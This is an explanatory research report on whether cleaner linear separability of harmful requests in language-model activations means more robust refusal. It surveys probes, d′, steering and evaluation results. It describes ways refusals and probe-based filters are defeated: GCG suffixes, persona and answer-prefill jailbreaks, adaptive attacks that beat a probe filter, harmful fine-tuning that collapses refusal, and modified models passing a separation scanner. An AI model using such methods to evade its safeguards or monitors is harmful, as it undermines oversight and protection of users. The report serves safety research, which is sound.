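# Does cleaner linear separability of harmful content mean a model is more robustly safe?

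## What linear separability and robust safety mean

Chat models such as Llama and Claude learn during training to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on robbing a bank. Harmful and harmless requests also produce different numerical values inside a model, which a simple linear classifier can usually tell apart. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted such classifiers to 12 small language models with only 100 examples of each kind of request. On average, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one about 98% of the time. Refusal is far less dependable. When Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six chat models on a hundred harmful examples each, refusal fell from above 90% to 6% or less.

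Linear separability measures how well a flat boundary divides the traces that harmful and harmless content leave inside a model. Robust safety means that the model keeps refusing harmful requests when people try to get around its refusals. Developers have begun to build safeguards on linear classifiers, so it matters to them whether greater separability brings more robust safety. For instance, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a linear classifier on the internal states of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, as a first filter that takes little compute, against attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

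### Activations, layers and the chat template

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Both compute an update, and the model adds it to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step as

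h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the running total after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the total after attention adds its output. An activation, or hidden state, is the value of this total for one token at one layer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, each activation is a vector of 896 numbers, so a request of 20 tokens produces 480 such vectors. Reading an activation requires choosing a layer and a token.

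The choice of token matters because software wraps the user's request in a chat template before a chat model receives it. The template is a fixed set of formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. At the request's last token, the model has processed the whole request. The template's last token comes a few tokens later, and there the model computes the first token of its answer. In Llama-3.1, this last template token is a line break after the assistant's header. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, took readings at both positions and found that they can differ, so a claim about separability is incomplete unless it names the position.

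### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that turns an activation h into a single score,

s = w·h + b

where w is a direction in activation space and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b. The model itself does not change. Researchers run the model on requests that they have labelled harmful or harmless, save the activation at the chosen layer and token, and look for a direction along which the harmful requests score high. They then test the probe on requests that they held back.

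Logistic regression is the usual way to find the direction. It converts each score into a probability that the request is harmful, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to fit these probabilities to the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Cao and colleagues fitted their classifiers on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on 288 of each. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections, and the harmless ones came from two sets of ordinary instructions.

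A cruder method needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation over the harmful requests, μ_H, subtracts the average over the harmless ones, μ_N, and scales the result to length one:

w = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

If both classes scatter equally in every direction, this difference of means is the best linear direction for separating them. Across the 12 models, Llorente-Saguer's difference-of-means probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 97.5% of the time, nearly as often as probes that optimised the ranking directly (98.2%).

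Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, distinguish the harmfulness of a request from the harmfulness of the answer. In one of their examples, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. A probe for harmful requests scores the prompt at 0.998, while a second probe, which they trained to predict unsafe answers, scores the same prompt at 0.069. Both scores are right, because the request is harmful and the answer is not. This report's question is about the separability of requests. High separability shows that the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

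When a model changes, researchers can fit a new probe or apply the old one unchanged, as a frozen probe. A frozen probe tests whether the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests still differ in the same way as before, whereas a new probe only tests whether they differ in some way.

### How clean is a clean split?

A probe outputs a score, so using it as a safeguard requires a threshold above which a request counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Since most users ask harmless things, a usable filter must keep false alarms rare. One common measure is therefore the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful requests that score above a threshold only 1% of harmless requests exceed.

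AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does away with the threshold. As Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, explain for medical tests, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because only the order of the scores counts, AUROC carries no information about how far apart the two groups lie. Distance is what d′ ("d-prime") measures:

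d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, the two measures are tied together. Draw one harmful and one harmless request at random. The difference between their scores is also normal, with a mean of d′σ and a standard deviation of σ√2, and the harmful request wins whenever that difference is above zero. Hence

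AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, give this relation together with one for the true-positive rate, which at a 1% false-positive rate comes to Φ(d′ − 2.33). The table applies both.

| d′ | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false positives |
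|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 3.04 | 0.984 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 100% |

Suppose a model starts with a d′ of 8 and fine-tuning cuts it to 3.04, or 38% of its original value. AUROC falls only from 1.000 to 0.984, but a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate now misses about a quarter of the harmful requests, even after someone resets its threshold.

The starting value of 8 is illustrative, but the 38% is the median that Cao and colleagues measured with frozen probes at the template's last token, in models whose refusal had weakened after fine-tuning on harmless data. AUROC never fell below 0.981 in these models. At the original threshold, however, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, because the harmful scores had moved towards the harmless side.

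Real scores need not be normal, and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can be worse than the formula implies. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with nine billion parameters, and found an AUROC of 0.94. If its scores were normal with equal variance, its true-positive rate would be about 44%, but the measured rate was 30%. AUROC is therefore close to useless for deciding which of two models has the cleaner split when both have probes with an AUROC above 0.99, as all eight of the chat models that Cao and colleagues started from do. A comparison needs d′ or the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

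### Changing activations

Probes read activations without changing them, so they can't show whether a direction affects behaviour. To test that, researchers alter the activations and observe what the model does. Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction of length one and α sets the size and sign of the change. Ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which removes only the part of h that lies along v. Ablating one such direction, the refusal direction, makes a chat model stop refusing.

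### Robust safety and its two tests

Almost any current chat model refuses a plainly worded harmful request most of the time. To be robustly safe, a model must also keep refusing under jailbreaks and after fine-tuning.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attacker may append a string of characters found by computer search, ask the model to play a persona, switch between languages, or write the opening words of the answer and let the model continue. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given attack. Results depend heavily on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning the attacker knows the defence and designs against it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe used as a filter, with an AUROC of 0.933, blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none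 of 300 adaptively attacked prompts.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a small set of new examples, whereas a jailbreak changes only the prompt. An attacker needs a copy of the weights or access to a company's fine-tuning service. Ten to a hundred harmful examples can be enough for the attack, according to Lee and colleagues. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without anyone intending it. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,600 ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs, none of which presented bank robbery as acceptable. The model had refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after this training it offered a plan that began with researching the bank's security. The same amount of training on school mathematics problems left the refusal intact.

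Scoring either test is complicated because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts for both explicit refusal and safety, using an automated judge to score safety. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 responses. In 92% of these, the model had not refused in any recognisable form, but the judge rated the response safe. Studies that count refusals and studies that count harmful answers can therefore report different levels of safety for the same model.

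Refusing to answer is also different from not knowing the answer. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still know how, and an attack that defeats the refusal can extract that knowledge. If the model never learned the material, it has little to reveal even when it tries to comply. Developers can create such gaps deliberately. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and others trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered data, which removed knowledge used as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. An attacker would then have to supply the missing facts as well as overcome any refusal. This protection does not depend on the model telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it falls outside robust safety as defined here, although it may serve the same purpose.

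### Three readings of the question

"Does cleaner separation mean more robust safety?" could be a question about whether one model's refusal weakens as fine-tuning shrinks the gap between harmful and harmless requests. Frozen probes suit this reading because they measure the gap the same way before and after fine-tuning.

The question could also be whether, among different models, the one with the wider gap is harder to break. A finding from the first reading may not carry over to this one. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B kept 57% to 76% of their original separation at the template's last token even though they answered 11 to 20 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42% to 50%, but their compliance rose by at most 8 points. Within each family the ordering made sense, but the level of separation that went with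 weak refusal in one model went with fairly strong refusal in another.

Developers will care most about whether training that pushes the two classes further apart makes a model harder to jailbreak or harder to strip of its refusals. There is little direct evidence. The nearest example is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which uses a linear harmfulness probe to guide fine-tuning. This made a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its refusal direction substantially more resistant to attacks that write the start of the model's answer for it. But using a probe as a guide is not the same as widening the gap between the classes, and the attacks were not adaptive, so the paper calls the result a proof of concept.

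The readings include three views of how separability relates to safety. The most optimistic is that clearer separation makes a model safer, because a model can refuse only the harmful requests it can tell apart from harmless ones, and an attacker has to push a request further to cross a wider gap. Sceptics respond that separability is weak evidence of safety, because harmful and harmless requests can be just as separable inside a model that complies with both. Others hold that safety depends on whether recognising harm leads the model to refuse, so clear separation helps only to the extent that the model acts on it.

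## The case that clearer separation makes a model safer

If "How do I build an explosive device at home?" and "How do I build a birdhouse at home?" produced identical activations at every token of some layer, every later layer would treat them identically, and the model would have to refuse both or answer both. Sceptics accept this but doubt that a wider gap between the activations for harmful and harmless requests makes refusal more reliable.

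In a simple model of refusal, clearer separation reduces errors and means that a jailbreak must change a request's score by more. Suppose a chat model refuses whenever a request's score along the harmfulness direction passes a threshold halfway between the means of the harmless and harmful classes. If both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are d′ standard deviations apart, the model errs on a share Φ(−d′/2) of each class. This share is 16% at a d′ of 2, 2.3% at a d′ of 4, and about 3 in 100,000 at a d′ of 8. The average harmful request scores d′/2 standard deviations above the threshold, so a jailbreak that works by disguising the request must lower its score by at least that much.

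The calculation assumes that the model decides by reading this one score, which is the main point in dispute between the three views. It also assumes that the model can use only a flat boundary. Later layers are nonlinear, so a model could in principle tell two classes apart even where no flat boundary divides them. Poor linear separability therefore makes reliable refusal less likely but does not rule it out.

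A second argument is that a clear direction gives the people who operate a model something to monitor and steer. *SCANS* (2024) presents a steering method meant to stop chat models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method uses the hidden states to judge whether a request is harmful, and *SCANS* reports that the method's performance closely tracked the accuracy of that judgement. On monitoring, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* examined 11 models and found that different kinds of content become more separable in deeper layers. However, its guardrail for harmful prompts was a small neural network reading the final layer, and such a network does not need harmful and harmless prompts to be linearly separable.

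When *SCANS* steered the early layers of a model, the answers became less fluent and coherent. If the argument from steerability is right, steering should degrade answers less when the steered direction has little in common with other directions.

### Overlapping directions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, developed this argument in most detail. Their subject is toxicity, meaning rude or hateful text, and they start from the idea of superposition. A network has to represent many more features (properties of the text, such as its topic or its tone) than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

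E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

Each v is a unit vector, so v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. The absolute value gives opposite directions the same entanglement as identical ones, because moving along one means moving backwards along the other.

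Steering a model along one feature's direction has side effects when that direction overlaps with another feature's. Adding αv_i to an activation also changes its component along v_j by α(v_i · v_j). If the overlap, v_i · v_j, is 0.8, pushing an activation 10 units against toxicity also moves it 8 units along the other feature, which may relate to grammar or medicine. If the overlap is 0.1, the same push moves it 1 unit along that feature.

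Some overlap is unavoidable. For N directions in M dimensions, with N larger than M, the Welch bound gives a minimum for the worst case:

max E_i ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, this comes to √(8/44), or about 0.43. The bound applies to the most entangled feature, so any single feature can be less entangled than that. For example, three directions spread as evenly as possible in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5, which is exactly the bound. If one turns perpendicular to the other two, its entanglement drops to 0, but the other two then lie on a single line and have an entanglement of 1. A model can therefore represent toxicity very distinctly while its other features are heavily entangled with each other.

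Li and colleagues then asked what decides which features get a direction to themselves. They trained a toy transformer with only four dimensions on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, which are simple random processes that step through a set of states. Each chain contributed four distinct sequences, and they counted each of the 12 sequences as a feature. They varied one chain's share of the training data and trained ten models on each mixture. When that chain was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward that of the other features, which was around 0.8, well above the theoretical minimum.

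If real language models behave the same way, filtering toxic text out of the training data may leave a model with a toxicity direction shared with unrelated, more common features. Adding toxic text should then make toxicity easier to isolate and remove.

### Training on toxic text to make toxicity removable

To test this, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The training data always included the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web text. They added posts from the forum 4chan, which made up from 0% to 25% of the data in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

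They measured separability with a linear probe on each of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They trained the probes to classify statements about minority groups as toxic or benign, using four-fifths of 8,960 texts from the ToxiGen dataset and testing on the rest. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average than probes on the clean model, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. More heads also reached the highest accuracies, which matters because the steering method intervenes only on the best heads.

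The accuracy gain of about one point is small. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B, where nobody knows how many features there are, so the claim that toxicity became less entangled there relies on an analogy with the toy model. A less entangled direction should classify more accurately, but a direction that overlaps heavily with others can also classify well.

Li and colleagues steered the models with inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads while the model writes. They shifted 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. The models then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. An automated service scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. To measure the damage from steering, Li and colleagues recorded the models'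 loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse prediction of the next token. The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10% toxic data.

| Steering | ToxiGen toxicity: clean | ToxiGen toxicity: 10% toxic data | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% toxic data | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
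| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the toxic data made the model more toxic, so its only benefit was making the model easier to control. With weak steering, the model trained with toxic data reached a toxicity of 16.3 on ToxiGen, below the 19.8 that the clean model reached under strong steering, and at a much lower loss (2.65 against 2.88). This is the best evidence for the argument from steerability.

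The advantage is much less clear on the other set of prompts, where the two models ended up about equally toxic at a similar loss. Medium steering reduced the toxicity of the model trained with toxic data to 14.3, with a loss of 2.85, while strong steering reduced the clean model's toxicity to 13.3, with a loss of 2.88. Li and colleagues also trained their probes on ToxiGen, so some of the larger gain on that dataset may not carry over to other text.

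The losses also fit the theory poorly. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the loss of the model trained with toxic data by 0.61. The probability of the correct next token therefore fell by about 24% in the clean model and 46% in the other (both geometric averages). If toxic data had made the direction less entangled, the same steering should have done less damage to the second model. The same nominal strength may have moved that model further, which would explain both its larger drop in toxicity and its larger rise in loss. In that case, comparing the models at equal strength is weak evidence about entanglement.

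Control did not keep improving as the amount of toxic data grew. Steered toxicity was lowest at 10% and rose beyond that, although it stayed below the clean model's level. The models' ability to recognise toxic text, which Li and colleagues tested with yes-or-no questions, kept improving up to 25%, even as the models became harder to steer away from toxicity past 10%. Li and colleagues reported probe accuracy only for the 0% and 25% models, so it is unknown how separable toxicity was in the 10% model, which responded best to steering.

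Other methods also worked better after toxic pretraining. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the model with 10% toxic data scored 27.5. A prompt asking for respectful output brought the scores to 32.1 and 29.1. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data made little difference, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. The DPO result matters to the optimistic view because DPO doesn't use a probe or a chosen direction, so the benefit can't be an artefact of the steering method. The benefit may still have a cause other than separability. A model trained on a lot of 4chan text writes more toxic text before DPO, which could give DPO more to correct.

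Finally, Li and colleagues attacked four variants of the model with GCG, a method that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that draws out a harmful answer. They ran it on 200 harmful requests from AdvBench:

| | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 80% | 46% |
| 10% toxic data | 82% | 38.5% |

Toxic pretraining alone did not lower the attack success rate. With strong steering, the rate was 7.5 points lower for the model trained on toxic data than for the clean model, a difference of 15 requests out of 200. If we treat the two results as independent samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Steering had a much larger effect, lowering the success rate by 34 points even in the clean model. Some of that reduction may come from steering's damage to the model's writing, since a model that predicts text badly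 also gives less useful answers to harmful requests. These pretrained models had never learned to refuse, so the attack tested whether steering could suppress harmful text, not whether a refusal would hold.

The experiment also used only two training runs for each mixture, so it gives a poor idea of how much the results would vary if it were repeated. It supports the fairly narrow claim that, in a small model, more exposure to toxic text made toxicity slightly easier to detect and often much easier to suppress, though the latter helps only if someone actually suppresses it.

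### Comparing models with wide and narrow gaps

Li and colleagues varied the training data of a single model. Others have compared finished models to see whether those with a wider gap are safer. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that runs safety tests on a model and then inspects its activations for the causes of any failure. In one case, Mistral-Small-24B, an open model from the French company Mistral, had a separation score of 1.89 and scored 26.74% on Flames, a safety test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak defence to the weak separation and recommend retraining such models to push the two classes apart.

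*DeepSight* labels the Flames results as attack success rates, but the 26.74% figure almost certainly means that about 27% of Mistral's answers were safe. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a bad result, though an attack success rate that low would be fairly good, and the benchmark's own paper, *Flames* (2023), scores models by the share of their answers that are harmless. The test is also hard. It has 2,251 adversarial prompts written by hand in Chinese, and the best model in the original paper gave harmless answers to 63.77% of them. A model that handles Chinese less well than its rivals could do badly on it for reasons unrelated to how it represents harm.

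The separation score is the distance between the average activation for safe content and the average for harmful content. Zhang and colleagues took it from *X-Boundary* (2025), a method for training a sharper boundary between the two. Unlike d′, the score is not divided by the spread within each class, so it depends on the scale of a model's activations. Multiplying every activation in Mistral-Small by 1,000 would raise its score from 1.89 to 1,890 without changing d′ or the accuracy of the best probe.

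Activations differ greatly in scale between real models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared three models layer by layer and found that Llama's activations were smaller than those of Pythia and GPT-J by a factor of between 4.8 and 20.1. Within each model, they grew by a factor of 3.1 to 8.8 over the five layers studied. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that peak activations increase with model size in most families, including Gemma 3. *DeepSight* gives Gemma-3-27B a separation score of 2,998.57, nearly 1,600 times Mistral's, but this ratio probably has more to do with the size of the two models' activations than with how well either one distinguishes harm.

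Zhang and colleagues argue that too much separation is also harmful, because it leaves a model unable to judge cases near the boundary. They cite Gemma, which has an enormous separation score but scored only 71.93% on a general safety benchmark and 39.87% on MedHallu, a test of spotting false medical statements. MedHallu has little to do with refusing harmful requests. There could be an ideal amount of separation, but a theory that attributes one model's failures to too little and another's to too much can fit almost any result unless it specifies the ideal in advance. *DeepSight* also has few models with which to find that ideal. Zhang and colleagues inspected the activations of 11 models, but included only six of them in their text safety tests. Those six differ in size, developer, training data and main language, any of which could affect both their activations and their safety.

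Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) presents a scanner that avoids the problem of scale by using d′. It is meant for people who download open models and want to know whether someone has removed the safety training. The scanner runs pairs of prompts through the model, including the explosive device and the birdhouse, and computes the difference-of-means direction and the d′ along it. A model passes if its d′ is above 3.5, and a value below 2 counts as critical. Google reasons that safety training creates the separation and that removing the training makes it collapse. The scanner therefore relies on the optimistic view, measuring separation instead of testing behaviour.

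*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) checked the scanner against the behaviour of 14 models by giving each 20 harmful requests. Models with a higher d′ tended to comply less often, with a correlation of −0.546 (p = 0.043). The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Much of this correlation comes from mixing different kinds of model. The 14 include ordinary chat models, base models that never had safety training, and models modified to comply with everything. Safety training affects both d′ and compliance, so the two would be correlated across such a mixture even if neither influenced the other. Among the seven ordinary chat models alone, Messenger's figures give a similar correlation of −0.56, but this depends on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had a d′ of 1.39 and complied with 95%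 of the requests. Without it, the correlation is 0.04. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest d′ of all, at 8.37, and complied with 30% of the requests, while Gemma-2-9B had a d′ of 4.66 and complied with 5%.

Measurement error could be hiding a real relationship among those six models. Messenger estimated each d′ from 16 pairs of prompts and used the same prompts to find the direction and measure the distance along it, which makes the result too high. For Llama-3.2-3B, resampling the prompts gave a 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95, and the published value lies outside that interval. The intervals of all six models overlap, and the data are too noisy to rank them reliably.

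The low end of the scale is more informative. All five models with a d′ below 2 complied with at least 75% of the requests, as one would expect if a model can't refuse what it can't distinguish. The scanner is less reliable at the high end, where two of the modified models had a d′ of 4.54 and 5.45, well above the pass mark, but complied with 100% and 97% of the requests. Messenger concludes that separation cannot certify a model as safe without a test of its behaviour. His own behavioural test used no jailbreaks, so it did not measure robust safety.

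## The case that separability says little about safety

Sceptics are not surprised that two of Messenger's modified models passed Google's scanner, because a successful probe does not show that a model is safe. The probe has to detect harm rather than another property that the harmful requests in a dataset share. The model has to use that information when it decides whether to refuse, and the refusal has to survive an attack. Any of these conditions can fail while the probe's AUROC stays above 0.99.

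Interventions such as amnesic probing, which erases a piece of information from a model's activations, can test whether the model uses that information. Doubts about what probes measure predate chat models and began in research on image classifiers and grammar.

### What a successful probe shows

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing the network. Part of their reasoning came from information theory. If a network computes layer Y from the input X, and layer Z from Y, then

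I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Later layers can lose information about the input but cannot add any. A model's activations therefore can't contain more information about whether a request is harmful than the text of the request does. What changes from layer to layer is how easily a linear classifier can extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone who needed to run away.

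Some of this information is easy to extract even from an untrained network. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels misclassified 8% of the test images. The error fell to 2% when the classifier was trained on the layer activations of a network with random weights. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline, and 0.5 may be too low for AUROC. Llorente-Saguer scored harmful and harmless requests along one random direction in each of the 12 models and kept the sign that gave the higher AUROC. The AUROC averaged 0.64 across the models and reached 0.74 in the chat version of Gemma-3-1B.

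### Fitting any labels at all

Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many inputs could fit random labels, which would make its readings meaningless. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how easily this happens. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on one line. The number of ways to divide the points into two classes that a flat boundary can separate is

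C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, of which 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 are separable. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions put one diagonal pair in one class and the other pair in the other class. When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2^N, so a flat boundary can separate the points however they are labelled.

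An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can perfectly separate 200 prompts in general position under any of their 2^200 (about 10^60) possible labellings. Only one of these correctly divides the prompts into harmful and harmless, and almost all the others are nonsense, such as labels assigned by coin toss. A random labelling is more likely than not to be separable until there are 8,194 prompts, when the chance is even. Perfect separation of the prompts used to fit a probe is therefore no evidence that the model represents harm, and any such evidence has to come from prompts held out of the fitting.

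A probe can score well even on held-out examples by memorising something that recurs in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

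| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. This favours linear probes, although even the linear one memorised a lot. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Comparing two chat models by probe accuracy could go wrong in the same way.

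*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the field, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences.

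Harmfulness is a property of a whole request, so a useful control has to test for other properties of the request that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from another subject, with probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position in the chain alone. The control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use information beyond position.

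A test of whether a probe detects harm should hold constant the dataset that the prompts come from. The usual data don't allow this, because every AdvBench prompt is harmful and every prompt from Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions, counts as harmless. Shuffling the labels within each dataset would change nothing, since they are all the same. A probe that has learned to tell AdvBench from Alpaca will therefore get the same score as one that has learned to recognise harm.

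Llorente-Saguer found a shortcut of this kind. All the AdvBench prompts ended in a punctuation mark, usually a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Testing on held-out prompts from the same two datasets would not have revealed the problem. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any probes.

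### Information that a model has no use for

Even when a probe detects the intended property, that property may be irrelevant to the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on pairs of sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. A probe could still tell past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy in one such model, compared with 82.9% in a model trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses.

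Most of this information came from the models' initial word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for individual words, learned earlier from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 63% in both models. That was still above the 50% expected from guessing, and tense was again about as readable in the model whose task didn't require it as in the one whose task did.

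They then built an artificial task in which the right answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and inserted an irrelevant letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information they do not need. Large language models have a great deal of capacity, and they also need to represent dangerous subjects for reasons unrelated to refusal. To predict text about explosives, for example, a model has to represent that the text is about explosives.

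Ravichander and colleagues concluded that a negative result from a probe can be more informative than a positive one. In Messenger's 14 models, low separation likewise went with high compliance, while high separation predicted little. Belinkov's review similarly concludes that probing can show how easy a property is to extract but not whether the model uses it. The review also describes a result that supports the opposing view. Lovering and others found that the easier a property was to extract from a model, the more consistent the model's predictions were with that property. Ease of extraction may therefore be a clue to what a model will use, though not proof.

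### Harm probes on unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) raised these doubts about harm probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained two probes for each of seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last token's representation at the last layer. One probe separated Alpaca from BeaverTailsEval and the other separated Alpaca from ForbiddenQuestions; both BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are sets of harmful prompts. They tested the probes on held-out prompts from the same sources and then on datasets not used in training, including HarmBench, a harmful set, and Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions.

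| Model | Harmful prompts used in training | Accuracy on familiar datasets | HarmBench requests flagged | Dolly instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 29.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 16.0% |
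| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% |

The probes on the other four models did no better, flagging at most 21% of the HarmBench requests. Larger models had no advantage. The probes on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 13.0% and 0.5%.

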